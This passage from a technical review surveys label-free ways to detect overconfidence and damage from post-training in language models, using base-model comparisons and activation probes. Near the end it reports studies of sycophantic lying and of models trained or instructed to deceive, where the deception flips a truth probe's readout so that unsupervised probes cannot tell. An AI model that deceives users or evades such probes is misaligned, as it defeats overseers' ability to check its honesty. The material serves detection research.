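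The same problem affects averages. Suppose a calibrated base model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The post-trained model might keep those 60 answers and correct the other 40. It would then be right every time, and a confidence of 1 would be justified.

Disagreements do limit how much the post-trained model can have improved, because it can only be right where the base model is wrong if the two answers differ. If the models disagree on a fraction $\pi$ of questions and the base model's average confidence $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ matches its accuracy, the post-trained model's accuracy is at most $\bar c_{\text{base}} + \pi$. Its average overconfidence is therefore at least

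$$\bar c_{\text{post}} - \bar c_{\text{base}} - \pi$$

For the LLaMA figures, a disagreement rate of 20% would imply an average overconfidence of at least 0.96 − 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.11, without any labels. The true value was about 0.25. If the disagreement rate were above 31%, this lower bound would be negative and could not show overconfidence.

### Fitting a temperature where the two models agree

Developers normally use labelled questions to choose the temperature, which is the divisor in temperature scaling. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model instead. Its method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities over multiple-choice options closest to the base model's. DACA ignores every question on which the two models prefer different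 options.

An example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions shows how disagreements affect the fit. The base model always has a confidence of 0.7 in its answer and gets 700 right. The post-trained model always has a confidence of 0.95, and it agrees with the base model on 800 questions. On the other 200, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of 0.3. No temperature can bring 0.95 down to 0.3, because a higher temperature only moves a two-way choice towards 0.5. Each disagreement therefore pushes the temperature towards infinity. (Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but with more than two, the best temperature can be finite if the post-trained model's close second choice is the base model's favourite.)

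Fitting all 1,000 questions gives the post-trained model a confidence of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Fitting only the agreements gives 0.70. Which is closer to the truth depends on what post-training did to the 200 disputed answers:

| Disputed answers the post-trained model gets right | Its overall accuracy | Confidence of 0.62 (all questions) | Confidence of 0.70 (agreements only) |
|---|---|---|---|
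| 120 of 200 | 74% | 12 points too low | 4 points too low |
| 60 of 200 | 62% | correct | 8 points too high |

Leaving out cases where the two models disagree works better when post-training has mostly corrected the base model's mistakes. If post-training has mostly added new mistakes, the method discards the evidence of damage. Luo and colleagues justify the choice by noting that post-training typically improves accuracy. That assumption is reasonable for recalibrating a good model, but someone looking for damage can't take it for granted.

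The evaluation used the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) and includes a simpler label-free method that needs no base model and corrects the probabilities by changing the order of the answer options.

| Model | Before | Reordered options | DACA | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
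| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA beat the labelled fit for three of the four models, but the labelled fit used only about 27 questions per subject. On its own, reordering the options removed 27% to 41% of the error, so some of the miscalibration came from the models' sensitivity to option order.

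On medical exam questions, the expected calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.251 after DPO, then barely changed (0.252) after a final stage of reinforcement learning. DACA reduced the error for all three versions to between 0.046 and 0.060.

For free-form answers, Luo and colleagues ask each model whether the post-trained model's answer is correct and treat "yes" and "no" as the options. On TruthfulQA, this cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.310 to 0.052.

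Like other forms of rescaling, the method does little to help identify individual errors. Luo and colleagues report higher accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold. But when confidences are lowered, fewer answers pass, which can raise their accuracy even if the ranking stays the same.

### Scoring the post-trained model's answer

The base model can also assess the post-trained model's answer directly, so that both confidences refer to the same thing. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, give the base model the question and the finished answer, and average the probabilities that it assigns to the answer's tokens:

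$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The score resembles cross-model perplexity from an unrelated verifier, but with an arithmetic mean.

The average of the token probabilities can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the post-trained model wrongly names Moose Jaw as the capital of Saskatchewan. The base model gives "Moose" a probability of 0.1 and then "Jaw" 0.99, because little else follows "Moose" in the name of a city. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.1, but the average is 0.545. The score can therefore be badly calibrated even if the base model is perfectly calibrated.

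Running a second model for every answer is expensive, so Tan and colleagues also trained a cheaper imitation:

1. Both models read the same questions and the post-trained model's answers to them.
2. A program records each model's final-layer hidden states, the activations from which it computes its next-token probabilities.
3. A linear map learns to turn the post-trained model's states into the base model's.
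4. For a new answer, the system applies the map and then the base model's output layer, which gives an estimate of the base model's token probabilities.

The map needs up to 10,000 training questions but not their correct answers. The table shows ECE averaged over the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B.

| Questions | Own token probabilities | Base model scores the answer | Linear map | Temperature from labels |
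|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |

Using the base model's scores removes most of the error on TriviaQA and MMLU, but about half on the other three sets. On those three, the remaining error is two to three times that of a temperature fitted with labels. SQuAD is an especially hard test because the prompt leaves out the passages that its questions refer to. The remaining error could arise because the base model is badly calibrated on these questions, or because it is calibrated on its own answers but not on the post-trained model's. Averaging token probabilities may also contribute.

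Asking for confidence as a percentage gave a lower ECE than the base model's scores in one case, Olmo2-7B on Natural Questions (0.203 compared with 0.230). The base model's scores had a much lower ECE than semantic entropy in every test, partly because entropy isn't a probability of being correct, even after Tan and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

Public checkpoints of Olmo2-7B let them apply the linear map after each stage of post-training. These are the ECEs on TriviaQA:

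| Confidence score | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Linear map to the base model | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

Token probabilities became less well calibrated at each stage, while stated confidence became better calibrated. A developer tracking only one of them would see either a decline or an improvement, depending on which they chose. The linear map worked well at every stage, which suggests that the hidden states retained much of the information underlying the base model's calibration after post-training.

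Scores from larger base models were better calibrated. In the Qwen2.5 family, their ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 at 7 billion parameters to 0.044 at 72 billion. The linear map also worked on new sets of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average ECE was almost the same whether it was trained on questions from the test dataset or from another one. The ECE of a temperature fitted with labels was 0.089 higher when the training questions came from another dataset.

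The design of the map affects calibration, however. Switching to a small neural network cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.139 to 0.050 for Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 0.039 to 0.153 for Llama-3.1-8B. Determining which design is better calibrated for a given model requires labels.

### Probabilities that cannot both be calibrated

The most general way to use a reference is to check whether any set of correct answers would make both models calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong et al.) calls two models mutually calibrated if such a set exists. If no such set exists and we trust that the reference is calibrated, the other model must be miscalibrated.

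In their example, two predictors estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The first gives 0.1 for half of the cases (group A) and 0.7 for the other half (group B). The second is a calibrated reference that always gives 0.5.

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the unknown rates at which investments double in the two groups. Since the reference is calibrated, half of all the investments double, so $r_A + r_B = 1$. The first predictor's calibration error is its average gap over the two groups:

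$$\tfrac{1}{2}|r_A - 0.1| + \tfrac{1}{2}|r_B - 0.7| \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl|(r_A + r_B) - 0.8\bigr| = 0.1$$

The error is at least 0.1 whatever the true outcomes are. The proof uses no labels, but it requires both predictors to forecast the same event. If the reference's forecast of 0.5 were for a different set of investments, $r_A + r_B$ could take any value and the bound would no longer hold.

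As with incoherent probabilities from a single model, a bettor could profit from the conflict, here by 0.1 per bet on average. Unless we assume that the reference is calibrated, we know only that the two predictors' calibration errors add up to at least 0.1, not which predictor is wrong.

To correct the first predictor, Kong and colleagues make the smallest change that removes the conflict. If the size of the change is measured by squared error, the probabilities move from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8. The average squared error of the predictions then falls by exactly 0.01 for every pair of rates that add up to 1. Calibration error may not fall. For example, if half the investments in each group double, it is 0.3 both before and after the correction.

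The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference. If only 45% of the investments really double, the correction leaves the squared error unchanged, and below 45% it increases the error. Kong and colleagues prove a general version, in which the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows.

A conflict proves miscalibration, but a miscalibrated predictor doesn't always produce one. Suppose the first predictor had answered 0.1 for one group and 0.9 for the other. Its average would match the reference's 0.5, and they could both be calibrated, so the method wouldn't change it. But if half the investments in each group double, the predictor is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.4, and the reference is too vague to reveal this.

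For language models, each prediction is an answer and a confidence. The base model chooses an option directly, while the post-trained model reasons first. Kong and colleagues round the confidences to the nearest 0.01 and count how often each pair of predictions occurs on unlabelled questions. A program then calculates what the post-trained model should report in each case to remove the conflict. The resulting list of corrections can be applied to new questions without running the base model.

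The table gives ECE for three pairs of 8B models. The simplest method in it keeps the post-trained model's answer and averages the two models' confidences.

| Benchmark and model | Base | Post-trained | Corrected | DACA | Average of the two confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| MMLU-Redux, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.101 |
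| MMLU-Redux, Ministral-3 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.061 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral-3 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.023 |

The correction removed between 47% and 87% of the error. Plain averaging did as well or better in five of the six cases, but it has no guarantee and must run the base model on every question. DACA was clearly better than the correction for LLaMA-3.1. Kong and colleagues attribute the correction's weak results there to the base model's many low-confidence answers, which place few constraints on the correct answers.

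Comparing with a reference that gave every option the same probability, instead of with the base model, barely helped. ECE on MMLU-Redux fell from 0.127 to 0.115 for Qwen3. Most of the improvement with the base model therefore came from question-specific information in its probabilities. Rounding confidences to the nearest 0.002 instead of 0.01 also changed the results, raising ECE on MMLU-Redux to 0.099 for Qwen3 but lowering it to 0.051 for LLaMA-3.1.

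### Base models reading long reasoning

An appendix to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* reports much worse results. Zollo and colleagues used the base versions of five Qwen3 models to score the outputs of the post-trained versions, which reason at length before they answer. They tried scoring the whole response and the final answer without the reasoning. The table compares both methods with self-consistency over 100 samples. Each cell gives calibration error followed by AUROC, averaged over the five models. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

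| Questions | Base model, answer only | Base model, whole response | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.807, 0.490 | 0.401, 0.385 | 0.037, 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.675, 0.544 | 0.362, 0.353 | 0.064, 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.608, 0.397 | 0.245, 0.418 | 0.168, 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.479, 0.504 | 0.245, 0.357 | 0.123, 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.346, 0.480 | 0.136, 0.429 | 0.204, 0.718 |

Base-model confidence had a lower calibration error than self-consistency only for whole responses on WebQuestions. Even there, its AUROC was below 0.5, so it did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

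Zollo and colleagues suggest that the base model can't judge the outputs well because the post-trained models reason at length and are more capable. The format may be a bigger problem for the answer-only scores. On the three science and general-knowledge datasets, the calibration error almost equals the post-trained models' accuracy, which averaged 61% on SciQ, 49% on TriviaQA and 38% on WebQuestions. We would expect this if the base model gave nearly every answer a probability close to zero. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a bare answer straight after it would have a low probability whether or not it was correct.

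Whole responses have the opposite problem, because the answer is a tiny part of the text. In a response of 1,000 tokens, lowering the probability of the decisive token from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces the geometric mean by less than half a percent. The score then depends almost entirely on the probability the base model assigns to the reasoning. Length can't be the only cause, though, since the reasoning models' own probabilities over whole responses still ranked answers better than chance.

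Style can distort the scores of short answers too. Suppose the base model expects a one-word answer and gives "Regina" a probability of 0.8 and "Saskatoon" 0.1. If the post-trained model writes "The capital of Saskatchewan is Regina.", the base model might give the seven tokens, including the full stop, probabilities of 0.05, 0.6, 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8. These average 0.72, or 0.62 with "Saskatoon" in place of "Regina". The gap between the right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, and the wrong answer looks more likely than not.

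Tan and colleagues largely avoided these problems by asking for brief answers and including five examples in the prompt. They acknowledge that they did not test long answers or complex reasoning. The two studies also used different models, so their results are compatible. A base model can judge short answers well when the format is familiar and still judge other answers poorly.

Results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU support this explanation. When the post-trained model answered with a letter and no reasoning, the base model's probability for that letter had an ECE of 0.038 in Tan and colleagues' tests. When the post-trained model reasoned first, the same kind of score had an ECE of 0.113 in Kong and colleagues' tests. In the second case, the base model saw only the question, so its probabilities couldn't reflect the post-trained model's reasoning. The prompts also differed in other ways, and none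 of these studies changed only the reasoning.

### Missing and unreliable base models

Many developers of commercial models don't release the base versions. The linear map can't work without them, because it needs the base model's hidden states and output layer. DACA needs only a reference that answers the same multiple-choice questions. Luo and colleagues used it to recalibrate GPT-4o on medical exam questions with small base models from other developers:

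| Reference | ECE of the reference | ECE of GPT-4o afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.212 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.044 | 0.070 |

All three references removed most of the error, and the better-calibrated ones worked slightly better. But an unrelated base model contains no information about how GPT-4o behaved before post-training, so it can't be used to tell whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

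A released base model may be poorly calibrated. Ministral-3's base version had an ECE of 0.135 on CommonsenseQA, and DACA barely changed the post-trained model's ECE, from 0.169 to 0.167, while slightly worsening its Brier score. Averaging the two models' confidences gave an ECE of 0.023, probably because the base model was underconfident and the post-trained model overconfident, but a developer couldn't have counted on these errors cancelling.

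A small number of labels can help choose the reference. Kong and colleagues measured how many graded questions it took to confirm that the base model had a lower ECE than the post-trained one. The average was below 200 in eight of nine model-benchmark combinations, and 750 for Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA. The test shows only which model is better calibrated on those questions, so Ministral-3's base version passes despite its ECE of 0.135.

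The hardest case is a well-calibrated base model that lacks information added in post-training. Suppose post-training included documents about a drug approved after pretraining ended. The base model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.1, and the post-trained model gives it 0.95. A method that uses the base model as its standard would treat the new knowledge as overconfidence. If the documents contained a wrong dose, the models could give that dose the same probabilities, 0.1 and 0.95, and the base model's low probability would be justified.

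The comparison can find the answers that post-training changed most, but it can't always distinguish learning from damage. A developer who can grade a few hundred answers could start with those in which the model's confidence rose most after post-training.

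## Reading from activations what a model represents as true

A model that confidently names Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan may have activations that mark this claim as false. In that case, the model still contains the information needed to catch the mistake, and the damage is in how it reports that information. If the activations mark the claim as true, reading them gives no warning. The information about truth that activations carry is called latent knowledge. It might help determine whether a rise in confidence was justified, which a comparison with the base model often can't show.

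A method that only classifies claims as true or false from a model's activations would miss some damage, such as overconfidence, even if it read the activations well. After reinforcement learning, a model may be certain of answer A on questions where A is right only 60% of the time. The method would mark A as true every time, as the model does, even if the activations still encoded the original probability of 0.6. To detect the overconfidence, it would have to recover a calibrated probability from the activations.

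Researchers can train a probe to tell true statements from false ones if they have labels, but otherwise they need another way to recognise which pattern in the activations represents truth.

### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the same principle as coherence checks on a model's answers, that a claim and its negation can't both be true, but applies it to activations. The method has four steps:

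1. A program writes each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. The model reads both versions, and the program records its activations at the last token.
3. The program subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
4. A linear probe learns to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true, by minimising a loss that uses no correct answers.

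If $p^+$ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ its probability for the "No" version, the loss on one question is

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. For the question "Is Regina the capital of Saskatchewan?", some possible outputs have these losses:

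| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer the question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85 in the first row.

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose that in principle needs none. The last two rows show a second problem, which affects detecting overconfidence. A probe that outputs a well-founded 0.6 has a higher loss than one that outputs certainty, so training pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1.

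Across ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% on five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude a sixth model, T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets. In the most relevant test, the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The information in the model's activations had not degraded along with its answers. However, this gap was caused by a misleading prompt rather than by training, and the prompt had little effect on most of the other models.

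### Other features with the same loss

Many features besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. If a probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the first term of the loss is $[h - h]^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$. A second theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss. It shows that, given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, some probe sorts them that way with the same loss.

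Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. In their experiments, training often did find them. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. In many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

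A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed a similar pattern, but the result was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. The activations still encoded the sentiment in these tests, but less prominently than the added feature.

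Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most. CCS may therefore succeed more because truth happens to be the most prominent difference between the two versions of each question than because of the logic of negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to make distracting features stand out less.

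### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of true-or-false labels that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't read activations. It uses the probabilities that a base model gives to the words "True" and "False" after seeing other labelled examples. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score of a labelling is

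$$U = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

Here $I$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ is a constant, initially 50. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests the labels all follow one concept.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) the reverse of (3). The probabilities below are invented to show how the score works.

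| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | $I$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.4 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first labelling easily beats the second, because approving of honesty makes it easier to predict disapproval of cheating. But calling everything true scores best of all, since a run of identical labels is easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

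1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the examples labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
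5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and can revise earlier labels along the way.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of CCS and of models fine-tuned on outside labels. The outside labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgement per example for the third.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
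|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The CCS figures overstate how well the method would work without labels, because labels were used to choose the best layer and to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". ICM does not need labels to make that second choice, since the pretrained model has already learned how the word "True" is used. But ICM can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the pretrained model. It failed completely when the "better" poem in each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

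A developer could use ICM to look for damage by having the base model label the post-trained model's answers, then flagging confident answers that the base model labels false. Wen and colleagues didn't test this. As in other comparisons with a base model, facts learned during post-training could look like mistakes.

### How much simpler methods achieve

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) compared ICM's published results with methods that need much less compute, using the same datasets. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label brought its accuracy to within a percentage point of what it reached with correctly labelled examples, so much of the gain evidently came from learning the format of the task. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Fine-tuning on the model's own first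 guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for both datasets, but not for TruthfulQA.

The TruthfulQA result also relies on some information from the answer key, which ICM is supposed to work without. To decide which labels contradict each other, ICM's consistency check groups answers that have the same label in the answer key. If one answer in a group is obviously false, ICM labels the rest false too, even when the model is unsure about them. This probably explains only part of ICM's accuracy, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency check made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

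Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping the search at its peak would require the correct labels, which the method's intended users don't have. ICM is also slow because every new label requires checking all the earlier ones. Labelling 256 examples with a 70B model took hours on four high-end processors, while a method that repeatedly feeds the model its own predictions as examples took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

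With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the methods that don't use correct labels mostly gained nothing or fell to between 50% and 55%.

### Three stress tests

These datasets are also unusually favourable. About half of the examples are true, every example has a definite answer, and no other feature is more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) removed each of these advantages in turn. It tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting, along with repeated self-labelling as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. It also tested whether probes trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, would work on harder tasks.

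The first test added a distracting feature to GSM8K problems. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given a certain answer, chosen at random from two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer had a larger effect because it is more prominent in the activations. On another dataset, they tested whether the methods could tell if political statements were factually correct. Every method except combinations of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

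In the second test, the unlabelled training examples were mostly or entirely of one kind, as they would be if a developer collected answers from a model that is usually right. CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every GSM8K solution was correct. This makes sense, because every "True" version is then true and every "False" version is false, so subtracting the average for each word also removes the information about truth. Surprisingly, they did as well or better when every solution was wrong. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no fully unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at recognising malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70B model but only 0.67 with an 8B one.

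The third test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean a method treated both kinds of statement alike. The share was below 60% for every method, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. High confidence in a label therefore didn't mean that the question had a correct answer.

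No method was reliable on all three tests. Combining several probes or adding labels from the easy task helped only partly, and cluster normalisation did not appreciably help when the prompt included the professor's answer. All the tests used base versions of Llama 3.1, so they measure how hard it is to find truth without labels before any post-training, which could make it harder. The tests also used labels to choose the layer and the direction of the unsupervised probes. Canavan and colleagues point out that in deployment, people might not notice that a method had failed until the failure caused serious harm.

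### Truth probes before and after post-training

The best evidence on whether post-training preserves the signal comes from probes trained with labels. These probes can show whether the information is still in the activations, but not whether a method without labels could find it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Their probe is a direction $t$ in activation space, calculated as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The probe gives a new statement with activation $h$ a probability $\sigma(h \cdot t)$ of being true. They trained it on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it unchanged to the fully post-trained version. For each row of the table, they trained the probe on the other five topics.

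| Statements about | Accuracy, probe from the post-trained model | Accuracy, probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On average, the base model's probe did as well on the post-trained model as a probe trained on that model. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also changed its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction. These results fit the earlier finding that a linear map can recover a base model's confidence from the post-trained model's hidden states. But Du and colleagues tested short, unambiguous statements from existing datasets, not a model's confident wrong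 answers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked each model science and mathematics questions, first with no added context and then as a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. Probes trained with labels on other kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts and logic, had to distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8B and 70B Llama models, and 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

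The activations still contained the information, because a probe trained on all kinds of truth, including labelled examples of sycophancy, worked well on every kind. Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the activations, so a probe trained only on the others no longer detects them. Some sycophantic answers may not be lies, though. A self-described expert's opinion can be a reason to change an answer, and if the model changed its answer for that reason, its activations might represent the new answer as true.

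The two studies are compatible. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities can survive post-training even if post-training changes how the model represents answers given to please a user. A probe's good results on simple facts are therefore weak evidence that it will work on the answers training affects most. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that just adding an instruction to judge correctness changed a probe's direction and how well it transferred, so here too a base model and its chat version need the same prompt.

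A probe can also still separate true statements from false ones but score them the wrong way round. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied a truth probe to models that answered deceptively. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with rewards to deceive, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.000, so reversing the probe would give a perfect score. The same reversal occurred when the model was only instructed to deceive, once its behavior matched that of the trained model, and both scored 0.000 in all eight comparisons. Before their behavior was matched, the AUROC for the instructed model had stayed above 0.98, which made reward training seem responsible. Someone with labels would notice the reversal immediately, but CCS cannot detect it because its loss is the same in both directions.

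Training can also make answers worse while a probe keeps working. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of Olmo-3-7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information given in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a probe for the same information showed no trend. This is close to the pattern latent-knowledge methods are meant to find. But the result concerns information in the prompt, not facts about the world, and the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

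### Confident errors layer by layer

Huang and colleagues looked inside models for signs that a confident answer was about to be wrong. They used the logit lens, which needs no labels and no trained probe. A model passes its activations through a series of layers and turns only the last layer's into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\bigr)$$

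Here $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$, $W$ is the model's output layer, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. The result shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at layer $l$.

Huang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that both had a final confidence of at least 0.95. In the post-trained 32-layer Mistral-7B, the leading token stopped changing at layer 27.3 on average for right answers and 28.4 for wrong ones. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the averages were 35.4 and 35.3. The gap between the two highest raw scores stayed near zero for the first 85% of the layers, then grew to more than 4. A gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the next. Right and wrong answers followed nearly the same path, so Huang and colleagues conclude that confident errors give no early warning.

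That conclusion is too broad, because an appendix to the same paper reports that probes trained with labels could distinguish confident right answers from confident errors. With 2,000 of each, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.74 at layer 8 and between 0.75 and 0.81 at layers 16 and 24. After ten passes of ordinary DPO, the figures were 0.774 at layer 16 and 0.786 at layer 24. The activations therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that the logit lens could not show.

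The probes may have picked up something simpler than truth, such as which dataset a question came from. Confident errors were more common on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA. In the published breakdown for Mistral-7B, PopQA supplied 72% of the confident errors but only 50% of the confident right answers. A probe that recognised only the dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.61. The results also can't show how post-training changed the signal, since the real base model made far too few confident errors for this test.

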